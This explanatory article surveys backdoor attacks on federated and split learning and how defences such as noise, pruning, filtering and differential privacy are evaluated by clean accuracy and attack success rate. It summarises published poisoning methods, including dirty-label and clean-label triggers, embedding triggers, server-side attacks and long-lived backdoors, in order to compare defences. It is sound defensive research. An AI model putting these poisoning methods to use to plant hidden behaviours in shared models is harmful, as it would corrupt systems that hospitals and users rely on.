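# Comparing backdoor defences in federated and split learning by clean accuracy and attack success rate

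## Federated learning, split learning and backdoors

Federated learning and split learning let several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. The raw data stays with its owners, and the parties exchange something computed from it. This is useful when hospitals cannot freely exchange patient records, or when phone users do not expect to upload everything they type. Because nobody can inspect everyone's data or check everyone's work, a dishonest party can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Researchers have proposed many defences and compare them mainly by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs carrying the signal that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class.

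A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers using adjustable weights. To train it, a computer runs an example through the layers and compares the output with the correct answer (the label) to compute the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then works back through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Federated learning, vertical split learning and U-shaped split learning divide these steps among the parties in different ways.

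### Federated learning

Here every participant, or client, trains a copy of the whole network. Google researchers proposed the method with phones in mind. In the procedure of McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a central server begins each round by picking a random fraction of the clients and sending them the current weights, $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ makes one or more passes over its own data, adjusting its copy as it goes, and returns the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

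$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in the sum. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their copies count for 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the new model. This is federated averaging. Subtracting the old weights from both sides gives the same rule in terms of changes:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

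The bracket on the right is the client's update. A client with one per cent of the data changes the shared model by a hundredth of its update, so an honest client has little influence on the result. A client can gain more influence by submitting a much larger update than ordinary training produces, which is why some defences cap the length of updates.

Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. When the models had started from different random weights, the average performed badly. When they had started from the same weights, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model. For this reason, federated learning starts all clients from the same weights in every round. This also makes the clients' updates comparable,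 so a server can look for outliers. But honest updates differ too, because the data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that one person's phone holds different data from another's.

### Vertical split learning

Split learning divides the network itself into parts, which suits weak devices because each client does less computation. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reported that when 100 clients trained an image classifier, each performed about 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations under split learning, compared with 29.4 trillion under federated learning. The saving in communication was less consistent. In another of the paper's comparisons, each client exchanged 6 gigabytes under split learning and 3 under federated learning when there were 100 clients, but 1.2 gigabytes under split learning and 2.4 under federated learning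 when there were 500.

In the vertical form, the clients hold different features of the same records. Vepakomma and colleagues gave the example of a radiology centre with a patient's scans and a pathology laboratory with the same patient's test results. Each client has a bottom model, the first layers of a network for its own features, and the server has the top model and the labels. The naming in this area is a mess. Several papers, among them Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, call the arrangement vertical federated learning, while Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, call it simply split learning. Cho and colleagues break one training step into five parts:

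1. The server picks a batch of records and tells every client which ones.
2. Each client $i$ runs its features $x_i$ through its bottom model $B_i$ and sends the server the output, a vector $h_i = B_i(x_i)$. This vector is the embedding.
3. The server joins the embeddings and runs its top model $T$ on them to get a prediction, $T(h_1, \dots, h_N)$.
4. The server compares the prediction with the label, computes the loss $\ell$, updates the top model and sends each client the gradient for that client's own embedding, $\partial \ell / \partial h_i$.
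5. Each client carries the calculation back through its bottom model and updates it.

A client never receives a label in this exchange, only the gradient in step 4. After training, the parties still have to repeat the first three steps to classify a new record.

### U-shaped split learning

Giving the server the labels can reveal sensitive information, such as which patients have a disease, so Vepakomma and colleagues also described a U-shaped network, which starts and ends with the client. In *SafeSplit*, Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) call the three pieces the head, backbone and tail. The client holds the head and tail, a few layers each, and the server holds the backbone, which usually contains most of the layers. The full network is $F = T \circ B \circ H$, which applies the head first, then the backbone, then the tail.

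The client runs its data through the head and sends the embedding to the server. The server runs it through the backbone and returns the output, which the client passes through the tail to compute the loss from its own labels. The gradients travel back along the same path. The clients in this version hold different records with the same features, as in federated learning, but they train in turn. When client 1 has finished, it passes its head and tail to client 2, which continues training them with the backbone carried over on the server.

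### Who can run a defence

Common defences add noise, prune the model (set selected weights or neurons to zero) or filter out suspicious contributions. Each needs some form of access, and the party that has it differs among the three arrangements.

| | Federated learning | Vertical split learning | U-shaped split learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Each client: its own records | Each client: some features of every record | Each client: its own records |
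| Labels | Clients | Server | Clients |
| What the server receives | Updates, or only their sum | Embeddings | Embeddings, and gradients from the tail |
| Finished model | Full copy with the server and the clients | Top model with the server, one bottom model with each client | Backbone with the server, head and tail with the clients |
| Order of clients | In parallel | In parallel | One after another |

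A federated server has the most options for defence. It holds the complete network, so it can prune it, and it can shrink or discard individual updates before averaging. But updates leak information about the data behind them, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this helps the attacker, since the server can no longer spot an anomalous update or trace it to anyone. Adding noise is more compatible with secure aggregation than filtering is. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes how each client can add noise to its own contribution before the protocol combines them, though this defence depends on the clients to carry it out.

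In vertical split learning, the server can filter embeddings, add noise to them or prune the top model, and it has labels for checking its predictions. It has no access to the bottom models. Comparing clients is also harder than in federated learning because, as Cho and colleagues argue, there is no reason to expect embeddings of different features to be similar. A scan and a blood test, for example, should not produce similar vectors.

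The server in the U-shaped arrangement has neither the labels nor the last layers, so it cannot measure the accuracy of the network it helps train. It can observe the embeddings that pass through it and the changes in its own backbone. Rieger and colleagues add that each client starts from its predecessor's weights, so even two clients with identical data would produce different changes, and the server cannot compare them as it could in federated learning, where clients start from the same weights. A backdoor from one client also passes to the clients that train after it. If the server waits until the end of a round to check for backdoors, it must also discard the training done by honest clients after the malicious one.

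### Backdoor, trigger and target class

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard illustration in *BadNets*, which studies a simpler situation where a customer pays someone else to train a network. They trained a classifier for American road signs that recognised stop signs correctly unless they had a yellow Post-it note on them, in which case it reported a speed limit sign. The note is the trigger, the speed limit sign is the target class, and the learned connection between the two is the backdoor. The classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, so a customer who tested it on a private set of clean photographs would have had no reason to reject it.

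Rieger and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a function. If $F$ is the honest network, $R$ the trigger and $L$ the target class, the backdoored network $F^*$ should satisfy

$$F^*(x) = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } x \text{ contains } R \\ F(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They also require that the correct label for a triggered input is not already $L$. Otherwise, if $L$ is "speed limit", correctly classifying a speed limit sign with a note on it would count as a successful attack.

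Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish pixel-pattern triggers, which the attacker has to add to the image, from semantic triggers, which are natural properties of the scene. In their example, a network labels all purple cars as birds, so the attacker does not need to alter the image. In split learning, the trigger can also be in the embedding that a client sends. *BadVFL*, an attack on vertical split learning, alters the client's local data, whereas *VILLAIN* (2023) puts the trigger into the embedding, which *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) describes as stealthier. With semantic or embedding triggers, there may be no altered image for a defender to find.

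The damage a client can do depends on how much of the training it controls. In federated learning, a client controls nearly everything on its own device, including its data, labels, training procedure and the weights it submits. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that eight malicious participants who controlled their submitted weights could make the model give the attacker's word half the time. When attackers could only alter their training data, it took 400 of them to get the same result.

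### Attackers who can change labels and attackers who cannot

A client that holds labels can falsify them. For example, it can put the Post-it note on pictures of stop signs, label them "speed limit" and train on them. Cho and colleagues call this a dirty-label attack. Clients can do this in federated learning and in U-shaped split learning. In U-shaped split learning, the client also computes the loss, so it can change the quantity that training minimises.

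In vertical split learning the server holds the labels, so the client can neither read nor change them. It also cannot change the loss or the features that other clients hold. This leaves a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to records that already belong to the target class, so that the network learns to associate the two. To find those records, the published attacks use label inference, guessing the labels from a little outside knowledge and whatever the training exchange reveals. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) assumes that the attacker has a small labelled set of similar data. The *VILLAIN* attacker starts with a single example of the target class and the gradients that the server sends back.

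Vertical split learning seems vulnerable to backdoors despite the handicap. Naseri and colleagues reached an ASR of 85% with two parties on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, while clean accuracy fell by 4%. Cho and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who knows every training label, because they think a defence should face a strong opponent, but even this attacker cannot change labels on the server.

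Most of these threat models assume that the attacker controls only a minority of the clients or data. Cho et al. and Rieger et al. assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and Dou et al. assume that most of the training data is benign. Any filter that treats the majority's behaviour as normal needs this kind of assumption.

### Malicious clients and malicious servers

The server can also be malicious. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a malicious client can read what the server sends in the rounds it takes part in, while a malicious server can read what every client sends in every round. Much of the research on malicious servers is about data theft. In *No More Guessing* (2026), for example, the server alters the model it sends out so that it can recover the clients' records from their replies, and the clients apply the altered weights without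 checking them.

Planting a backdoor from the server is difficult in split learning, because the server has neither the clients' data nor their layers and can influence those layers only through the gradients it returns. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, tried two methods. They reached an ASR of 100% at best on handwritten digits, but had little success on harder images or when the clients kept more of the layers, and concluded that split learning is highly resistant. Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), in *IBAS*, contradicted this conclusion with an attack in which the server replaces a small part of the incoming embeddings and their labels. On CIFAR-10, they reached an ASR of 96.9% with a clean accuracy of 86.2%, against 87.2% without any attack. Their server had the labels, but *Dullahan* (2024) describes a server-side attack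 for when the clients keep them.

Defences that the server runs cannot protect against a malicious server. Rieger and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that a server's operator is identifiable and has a reputation to lose, whereas clients are mostly anonymous devices. The comparisons of noise, pruning and filtering that follow also assume malicious clients and an honest server.

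## What clean accuracy and attack success rate measure, and why both are needed

Testing a backdoor defence requires measuring both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), because a defence can do well on one and fail completely on the other.

### The two formulas

Suppose a tester has a trained model $f$ and a test set $D$ of images $x$ with correct labels $y$, which nobody used in training. In symbols, clean accuracy is:

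$$\text{ACC} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}|}{|D|}$$

For the ASR, the tester adds the trigger to test images to make a second set, $D^*$, and counts how many of them the model puts in the target class $L$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x\in D^* : f(x)=L\}|}{|D^*|}$$

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) uses these formulas under the names main task accuracy and backdoor accuracy. The second name is confusing because a high backdoor accuracy is good only for the attacker.

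Both sides want clean accuracy to stay high. A sudden drop could alert the server, so Lachnit and Karame describe an attacker who seeks the highest ASR that costs no more than a set amount of clean accuracy, 5% in their experiments. The defender seeks the lowest ASR within a limit $\varepsilon$ on lost accuracy:

$$\min\{\text{ASR} : \text{ACC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{def}} \le \varepsilon\}$$

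Here $\text{ACC}_{\text{def}}$ is the accuracy with the defence, and $\text{ACC}_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy the model could reach without one.

A model can be damaged even when both numbers look good. Clean accuracy is an average over classes, so a defence that ruined one class out of ten would lower it by ten points at most. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an attack on federated learning, checked the target class separately and found that the number of its images that the model recognised changed by only three. A low ASR can also mislead, because an image that escapes the target class may still get a wrong label. If the model reads a stop sign with a note on it as a yield sign, the attack counts as failed but the car still doesn't stop. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered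 images that the model labels correctly.

### Whether images of the target class count

The ASR formula does not specify which images the tester puts in $D^*$. For example, a tester might add the trigger to all 10,000 images in a test set with 1,000 images in each of ten classes. Suppose the model is harmless and the trigger has no effect on it, so it still labels 80% of the images correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes.

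- It puts 800 of the 1,000 target-class images in the target class, which is correct.
- It mislabels 20% of the other 9,000 images, and one in nine of those errors lands in the target class. That makes $9{,}000 \times 0.2 / 9 = 200$ images.

The model has not been attacked, but it puts 1,000 of the 10,000 images in the target class, so its ASR is 10%. If the tester excludes the images that belong to that class, the ASR is 200 out of 9,000, or 2.2%.

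If ASR is measured on all test inputs, including those from the target class, a model with no backdoor has an ASR of $1/K$ whatever its accuracy $a$, assuming $K$ equally sized classes and evenly spread errors. If target-class inputs are excluded, its ASR is $(1-a)/(K-1)$, which falls as accuracy rises. With ten classes and 95% accuracy, that would be about 0.6%.

Researchers use both methods. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calculates ASR over the whole test set, as do Lachnit and Karame, who treat 10% as the level of guessing on ten classes. *BITE* (2022), on text classifiers, counts only inputs from classes other than the target. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) do the same in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, which presents a federated filtering defence called FedMAST. Rieger and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, described earlier, also excludes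 inputs from the target class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a third method, counting only inputs that the model labelled correctly before the tester added the trigger. In the example above, the ASR under this method would fall to 0% if the tester also left out the target class, and stay at 10% otherwise.

A reader can convert between the first two methods. If the model puts a share $h$ of triggered target-class images in the target class, then

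$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{K}\,h + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{ASR}_{\text{excluded}}$$

FedMAST reached an ASR of 0.95% and a clean accuracy of 94.77% on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the defence. This ASR excludes images of the target class. If the model recognised that class about as well as the others, its ASR on all the images would be about 10.3%. Lachnit and Karame report an ASR of 10.3% on all the images for one of their own runs after the attack had ended. Converted to FedMAST's method, their figure is about 1.8%, so the backdoor has almost gone in both cases, even though the reported ASRs differ about tenfold.

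### Useless defences that score well

Suppose a defence replaces the trained model with one that labels every image "frog". If the attacker's target class is "ship", the ASR is 0%, the best possible score, but clean accuracy is only 10% on ten equally sized classes. A defence that does nothing preserves clean accuracy but leaves the backdoor in place.

Lachnit and Karame found training settings under which the attack success rate (ASR) of an attack called FCBA fell to nearly 0% while clean accuracy fell to 10%. The attacker had scaled up its updates so far that training broke down. Someone who looked only at the ASR would mistake these runs for a successful defence.

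Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, give a more ordinary case. They trained an image classifier on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, for 200 rounds. The attack was a simple trigger patch like the one in *BadNets*. These are six of their results, with the ASR averaged over the last 20 rounds:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.77% | 97.88% |
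| Krum | 44.00% | 1.27% |
| Multi-Krum | 78.84% | 56.08% |
| FLAME | 78.00% | 93.39% |
| FLIP | 85.95% | 4.37% |
| FedBAP | 89.98% | 1.55% |

Krum has the lowest attack success rate, but its model misclassifies more than half of clean images. In each round it keeps only one client's model, the one closest to its neighbours, so it discards most of the honest clients' training. With no defence, clean accuracy is higher than with Krum, Multi-Krum or FLAME, but the backdoor works on almost every triggered image.

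### Trade-off curves

Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as the limit on the length of an update, the amount of noise or the share of neurons to prune. A stronger setting usually lowers the ASR and, beyond some point, clean accuracy as well. Plotting clean accuracy against ASR for many settings of a defence gives a trade-off curve. A row in a table like the one above is one point on such a curve.

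Yan and colleagues varied a setting of FedBAP that controls how quickly the defence steps up its countermeasures, with 40% of clients malicious and using a strong attack called A3FL. When the setting was below 3, the backdoor came back during training. At 3, the ASR stayed under 5%, and at 4, clean accuracy dropped noticeably. The default in the rest of the paper is 1, but in the tests with more malicious clients they raised it to 1.5 against one attack and to 3 against A3FL. Someone running a real server would not know which attack to expect, so those results probably make FedBAP look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

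*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a defence that retrains the model on a little clean data. With a learning rate of 0.001, the defence gave the best clean accuracy but failed against some strong attacks, while a rate of 0.1 badly reduced accuracy. *BackdoorBench* varied one important setting of each defence against two attacks and concluded that most defences are sensitive to a few such settings.

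Comparing two defences from one result each can be misleading, because accuracy and ASR change with a defence's setting. Suppose a paper reports defence A at 85% accuracy and 40% ASR, and defence B at 80% accuracy and 8% ASR. If a higher setting takes A to 82% accuracy and 6% ASR, A beats B on both measures, and B looked stronger only because A's setting was low.

One remedy is to limit how much clean accuracy a defence may lose, then run each defence as strongly as that limit allows. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) set the limit at 2% and had to reduce the amount of pruning in one defence to stay within it. It also found that when a backdoored model was retrained, ASR fell linearly as the defender accepted a greater loss of clean accuracy. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stopped pruning only when accuracy had fallen by more than 5%. The two papers would therefore run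 the same pruning method at different strengths, and differences between their results would partly reflect the different limits.

The honest clients' training settings also affect the ASR. Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 published attacks on federated learning and found that researchers had mostly chosen these settings ad hoc. They then ran A3FL against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. With the original settings, the ASR averaged 95.0% during the attack. With more training passes per client, smaller batches and a higher learning rate, it averaged 72.8% against the same defence, even though the attacker could retune its own settings in response. Clean accuracy was 85.4% with the original settings and 85.5% with the new ones.

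### When one defence dominates another

Lachnit and Karame use a definition from optimisation with several goals. Result $x$ dominates result $y$ if it is better on both counts:

$$\text{ACC}(x) > \text{ACC}(y) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ASR}(x) < \text{ASR}(y)$$

The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. In the table above, FedBAP dominates FLIP, and FLIP dominates Multi-Krum, FLAME and the undefended model. These rankings hold however a reader weighs accuracy against security, at least for that attack and those settings. *Closing the Gap* (2023), which deals with a different type of attack, draws a frontier for each defence by varying its strength setting, so readers can compare whole curves.

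FedBAP does not dominate Krum, because Krum's ASR is 0.28 percentage points lower. Both are on the frontier, so the definition alone gives no reason to prefer FedBAP, the defence that works. An accuracy limit does give a reason, because Krum is excluded if a defence may lower clean accuracy by at most five percentage points compared with the undefended model.

Without such a limit, a tester can only report how much clean accuracy a defence loses for each reduction in ASR. Compared with no defence, Multi-Krum lowers the ASR by about 42 points and clean accuracy by about 7. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) advises reading the two measures together and notes that whether a trade is good depends on the application. Multi-Krum's trade is probably bad for most applications, since the attack still succeeds on more than half of the triggered images.

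Another approach is to combine the two numbers into one score. *BackdoorBench* uses the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the amounts by which the defence lowers the ASR and clean accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence scores close to 1. But the formula gives equal weight to a point of ASR and a point of accuracy, which can produce odd rankings. On Yan and colleagues' figures, Krum scores 0.77, Multi-Krum 0.67 and FLAME 0.48, while the model that answers "frog" to everything would score 0.61. A single score is useful for sorting a large table, but the reader still needs both the ASR and the clean accuracy.

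### Three reference rows

A defence's results are hard to interpret without a comparison. The table below uses invented numbers for a ten-class problem, and its ASR excludes images that already belong to the target class.

| Row | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-free | 86% | 1.6% |
| Attacked, no defence | 85% | 96% |
| Ideal removal | 85.5% | 1.6% |
| Defence under test | 82% | 4% |

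The attack-free row comes from a model trained in the same way with no attacker, tested on the same triggered images. It gives the lowest ASR that a defence can reasonably reach, which is rarely zero. A trigger can cause errors without any backdoor, for example by covering part of the image or garbling a sentence. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that most of the errors credited to some stealthy attacks on text classifiers did not come from the trigger, and proposed reporting the difference between the two models' success rates:

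$$\text{ASRD} = |\text{ASR}(f_{\text{poisoned}}) - \text{ASR}(f_{\text{clean}})|$$

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also measures both models on the same triggered images. The correction can be large, since a harmless model discussed in a later section has an ASR of 37%.

The result for an attacked model with no defence shows whether the attack worked. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack called Neurotoxin. With a single malicious client, its ASR was only 0.76% under plain averaging with no defence, so the ASRs of 0.40% to 0.70% under the defences tested are little evidence that those defences work. With ten malicious clients, the ASR reached 63.50% with no defence, and the defences differed clearly, with an ASR of 0.56% under Krum and 64.83% under FoolsGold.

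Ideal removal is the result a server would get by discarding every malicious contribution and nothing else. It differs slightly from the attack-free row because the malicious clients' data is gone too, and with non-IID data those clients may have held examples that nobody else had. The row is useful for judging filters, which can accept malicious updates or reject honest ones. Against one attack, FedMAST accepted none of the malicious updates but also rejected 15.44% of the honest ones. Its ASR could hardly have been lower, and only a comparison with ideal removal would show how much accuracy it lost by rejecting honest updates. That loss may be small. In another run, where FedMAST kept rejecting the same few honest clients, clean accuracy went from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% in the final round.

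Testing the defence without an attack is also useful, because a server runs it whether or not anyone attacks. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* did this and found that most of the defences it tested barely harmed a clean model, except for one on a harder set of images. *SoK*, a review of 183 defence papers by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), lists results without an attack among the things that researchers report too rarely.

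### Which rounds the ASR comes from

A federated model's ASR changes as the model is updated each round, so researchers have to choose which rounds to report, and their choices differ. Yan and colleagues report the mean and maximum over the last 20 of 200 rounds. Qin and colleagues attack during the first 50 rounds and report the mean over rounds 51 to 60. Subramanian and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over the last 100 of 200 rounds. BackFed, a benchmark covered in a later section, uses its own measures.

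An invented example shows how much this can matter. Three defences face an attacker who stays active for 200 rounds:

- Defence A is a filter that learns slowly. The ASR is 30% up to round 100, 6% in rounds 101 to 180, and 1% after that.
- Defence B adds noise in every round and holds the ASR at 3% throughout.
- Defence C is a filter that makes one mistake. The ASR is 1% in every round except round 190, when it jumps to 61%.

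| Defence | Mean, rounds 51–60 | Mean, last 100 rounds | Mean, last 20 rounds | Maximum, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| C | 1% | 1.6% | 4% | 61% |

C is best in the first two columns and worst in the other two, and A is the reverse. B is never best or worst. Reporting the standard deviation would give readers some warning about C, whose result over the last 100 rounds would be 1.6% ± 6.0%.

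The maximum ASR matters because the operator of a federated system eventually deploys the model from one particular round. If training had stopped at round 190, defence C would have delivered a model with a working backdoor. Yan and colleagues report a real case in which Krum had a slightly lower mean ASR than FedBAP, but a peak of 11.06% in the last 20 rounds, compared with 2.51% for FedBAP. Some of their peak figures appear to be wrong, however. In four places in the full table, the peak ASR equals the clean accuracy to two decimal places, and in one of those the peak (48.01%) is below the mean (64.38%), which is impossible. Someone probably copied the accuracy into the wrong row.

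FedMAST's ASR also depends on which rounds are counted. Against the attacker who knew the defence, it was 1.53% over all 200 rounds and 0.95% over the last 100, compared with 32.84% and 26.23% for FLAME. When five of the ten clients in each round were malicious, FedMAST's mean ASR was 8.15%, but its ASR in the final round was 14.32%. In a test without stored history of earlier updates, FedMAST accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds and the ASR reached about 20%, which an average over the last 100 rounds would leave out.

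Clean accuracy can vary just as widely, so a tester should measure both over the same rounds. Against the 3DFed attack, FLAME's clean accuracy over the last 100 rounds was 87.55% ± 19.44%, which suggests that the model collapsed in some of them. A collapsed model may well have a low ASR too, for the same reason as the model that always outputs "frog".

### Repeated runs

The ± in FedMAST's results describes variation between rounds of training. Each round starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so 100 rounds of one run are much less informative than 100 separate runs. To measure how much a result depends on chance, researchers repeat the whole experiment with different random seeds, the numbers a computer uses to generate its random choices. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* reports the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in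 Latent Space* averages five runs. Lachnit and Karame fixed their seeds, which lets others reproduce their runs but doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

Luck affects results more in federated learning than in ordinary training, because the server picks clients at random. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, one of 100 clients is malicious and the server picks ten per round, so the malicious client takes part in an average of five of the attack's 50 rounds. It would take part in two or fewer rounds in about 11% of runs, and in eight or more in about 12%. A defence tested in the first kind of run would look much better than one tested in the second. The 0.28-point gap between Krum and FedBAP, or 28 images in 10,000, is therefore far too small to rank them by ASR.

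### After the attacker leaves

Attackers do not always stay until the end of training. Once they stop, the honest clients' updates gradually overwrite the backdoor, and how long this takes is a separate question from how high the ASR was at its peak. Lachnit and Karame measure it with the lifespan:

$$\text{Span}_\gamma = \max\{t : \text{ASR}(f_t) > \gamma\} - t_0$$

A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds from the end of the attack, in round $t_0$, to the last round $t$ in which the shared model $f_t$ still has an ASR above a threshold $\gamma$. The threshold is usually 50%.

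In the runs of A3FL against FoolsGold described above, replacing the original training settings with the better ones cut the lifespan from 994 rounds to 8 and the average ASR after the attack from 65.0% to 19.9%. ASR during the attack fell much less, from 95.0% to 72.8%. The 994 rounds may be an underestimate, because Lachnit and Karame stopped following the model 1,000 rounds after the attack.

The newest attacks are designed to last. In most of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100 and measured ASR at round 2,100, when both the attack and training ended. In a separate test up to round 3,000, with three malicious clients and no defence, the ASR of their attack stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. They report that conventional backdoors typically fade after 100 to 200 rounds. Qin and colleagues followed their attack for 2,000 rounds. Its ASR stayed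 close to 100% under several defences, including FoolsGold, and the attack lasted for up to 1,200 rounds under trimmed mean, a rule that drops the most extreme values before averaging.

A defence does not always deserve credit for a short backdoor lifespan. Lachnit and Karame report a lifespan of zero for the DarkFed attack against Bulyan, another filtering rule, with the original settings. However, ASR averaged only 11.2% during the attack, about what random guessing would give on ten classes, so the attack had barely implanted a backdoor.

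## How noise, pruning and filtering act on a backdoor

Noise, pruning and filtering each rely on a condition that may not hold. Differential privacy, the usual framework for adding noise, gives a useful guarantee only against a few attackers. Pruning needs clean data, and the usual filters need most clients to be honest.

### Differentially private training

Researchers developed differential privacy (DP) to protect people's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$,

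$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \delta$$

Here the procedure is training and the outcome is a trained model. If $\varepsilon$ is small, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of producing any particular model, so it is hard to tell from the model whether the record was in the data. The term $\delta$ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. The same limit also hinders an attacker, who needs a few records to change the model a lot.

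Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the standard method, DP-SGD. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training on small random batches. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick each of the $N$ training records with probability $L/N$, which gives a batch of about $L$ records.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ separately for each record $i$ in the batch.
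3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$: $\;\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise and divide by $L$: $\;\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$.
5. Adjust the weights using $\tilde g$ and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

Clipping with $C=1$ scales the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, down to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves any gradient shorter than 1 unchanged. One poisoned record can therefore move the average gradient by at most $C/L$. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma C/L$, so the noise multiplier $\sigma$ is the ratio of that standard deviation to the most one record can move the average. Fifty poisoned records whose gradients all point the same way can move the average by up to $50C/L$, but the noise stays the same size.

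Each training step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Abadi and colleagues' main contribution was the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound on the total. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, it gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, where the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes several later accountants, so two papers can report different values of $\varepsilon$ for the same clipping and noise. Comparing defences by $\varepsilon$ therefore requires knowing which accountant each one used.

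The noise often lowers accuracy a lot. According to the same survey, results depend heavily on the clipping limit, noise multiplier, learning rate, batch size and type of neuron. A poor result for DP-SGD in a comparison may therefore come from poor tuning.

### How the guarantee weakens with more attackers

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what the definition implies for an attacker who alters $k$ records. It takes $k$ changes of one record each to get from the clean dataset to the poisoned one. Each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so together they can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The same limit holds for averages over many training runs, including the average ASR. Leaving out $\delta$,

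$$\text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\text{ASR}_{\text{attack-free}}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and the attack-free ASR is 5%.

| Altered records | Largest multiplier | Highest possible ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 20.1 | No limit (the formula gives 100.4%) |

At three records this inequality no longer limits the ASR. Applying the definition to the triggered inputs that escape the target class gives a slightly better bound. Their share starts at 95% and cannot fall below $0.95 \times e^{-3}$, or 4.7%, so the ASR cannot exceed 95.3%, a limit too weak to help a defender.

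The $\delta$ term grows too. For a group of $k$, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives it as $\delta\,(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. This is about $11\delta$ in this example, which is negligible if $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$.

Ma and colleagues also used the bound to show that an attacker must alter at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ records to multiply the average success by $\tau$. Going from 5% to 50% takes at least three records at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at least 24 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Attackers can usually alter far more than that. For example, poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set means altering 2,500 images.

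These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may achieve much less. Ma and colleagues' attacks on private training achieved less than the theory allows, and they thought DP might protect better than the bound suggests. A large $\varepsilon$ therefore does not show that a defence fails, but the evidence for the defence has to come from experiments, as it does for pruning and filtering.

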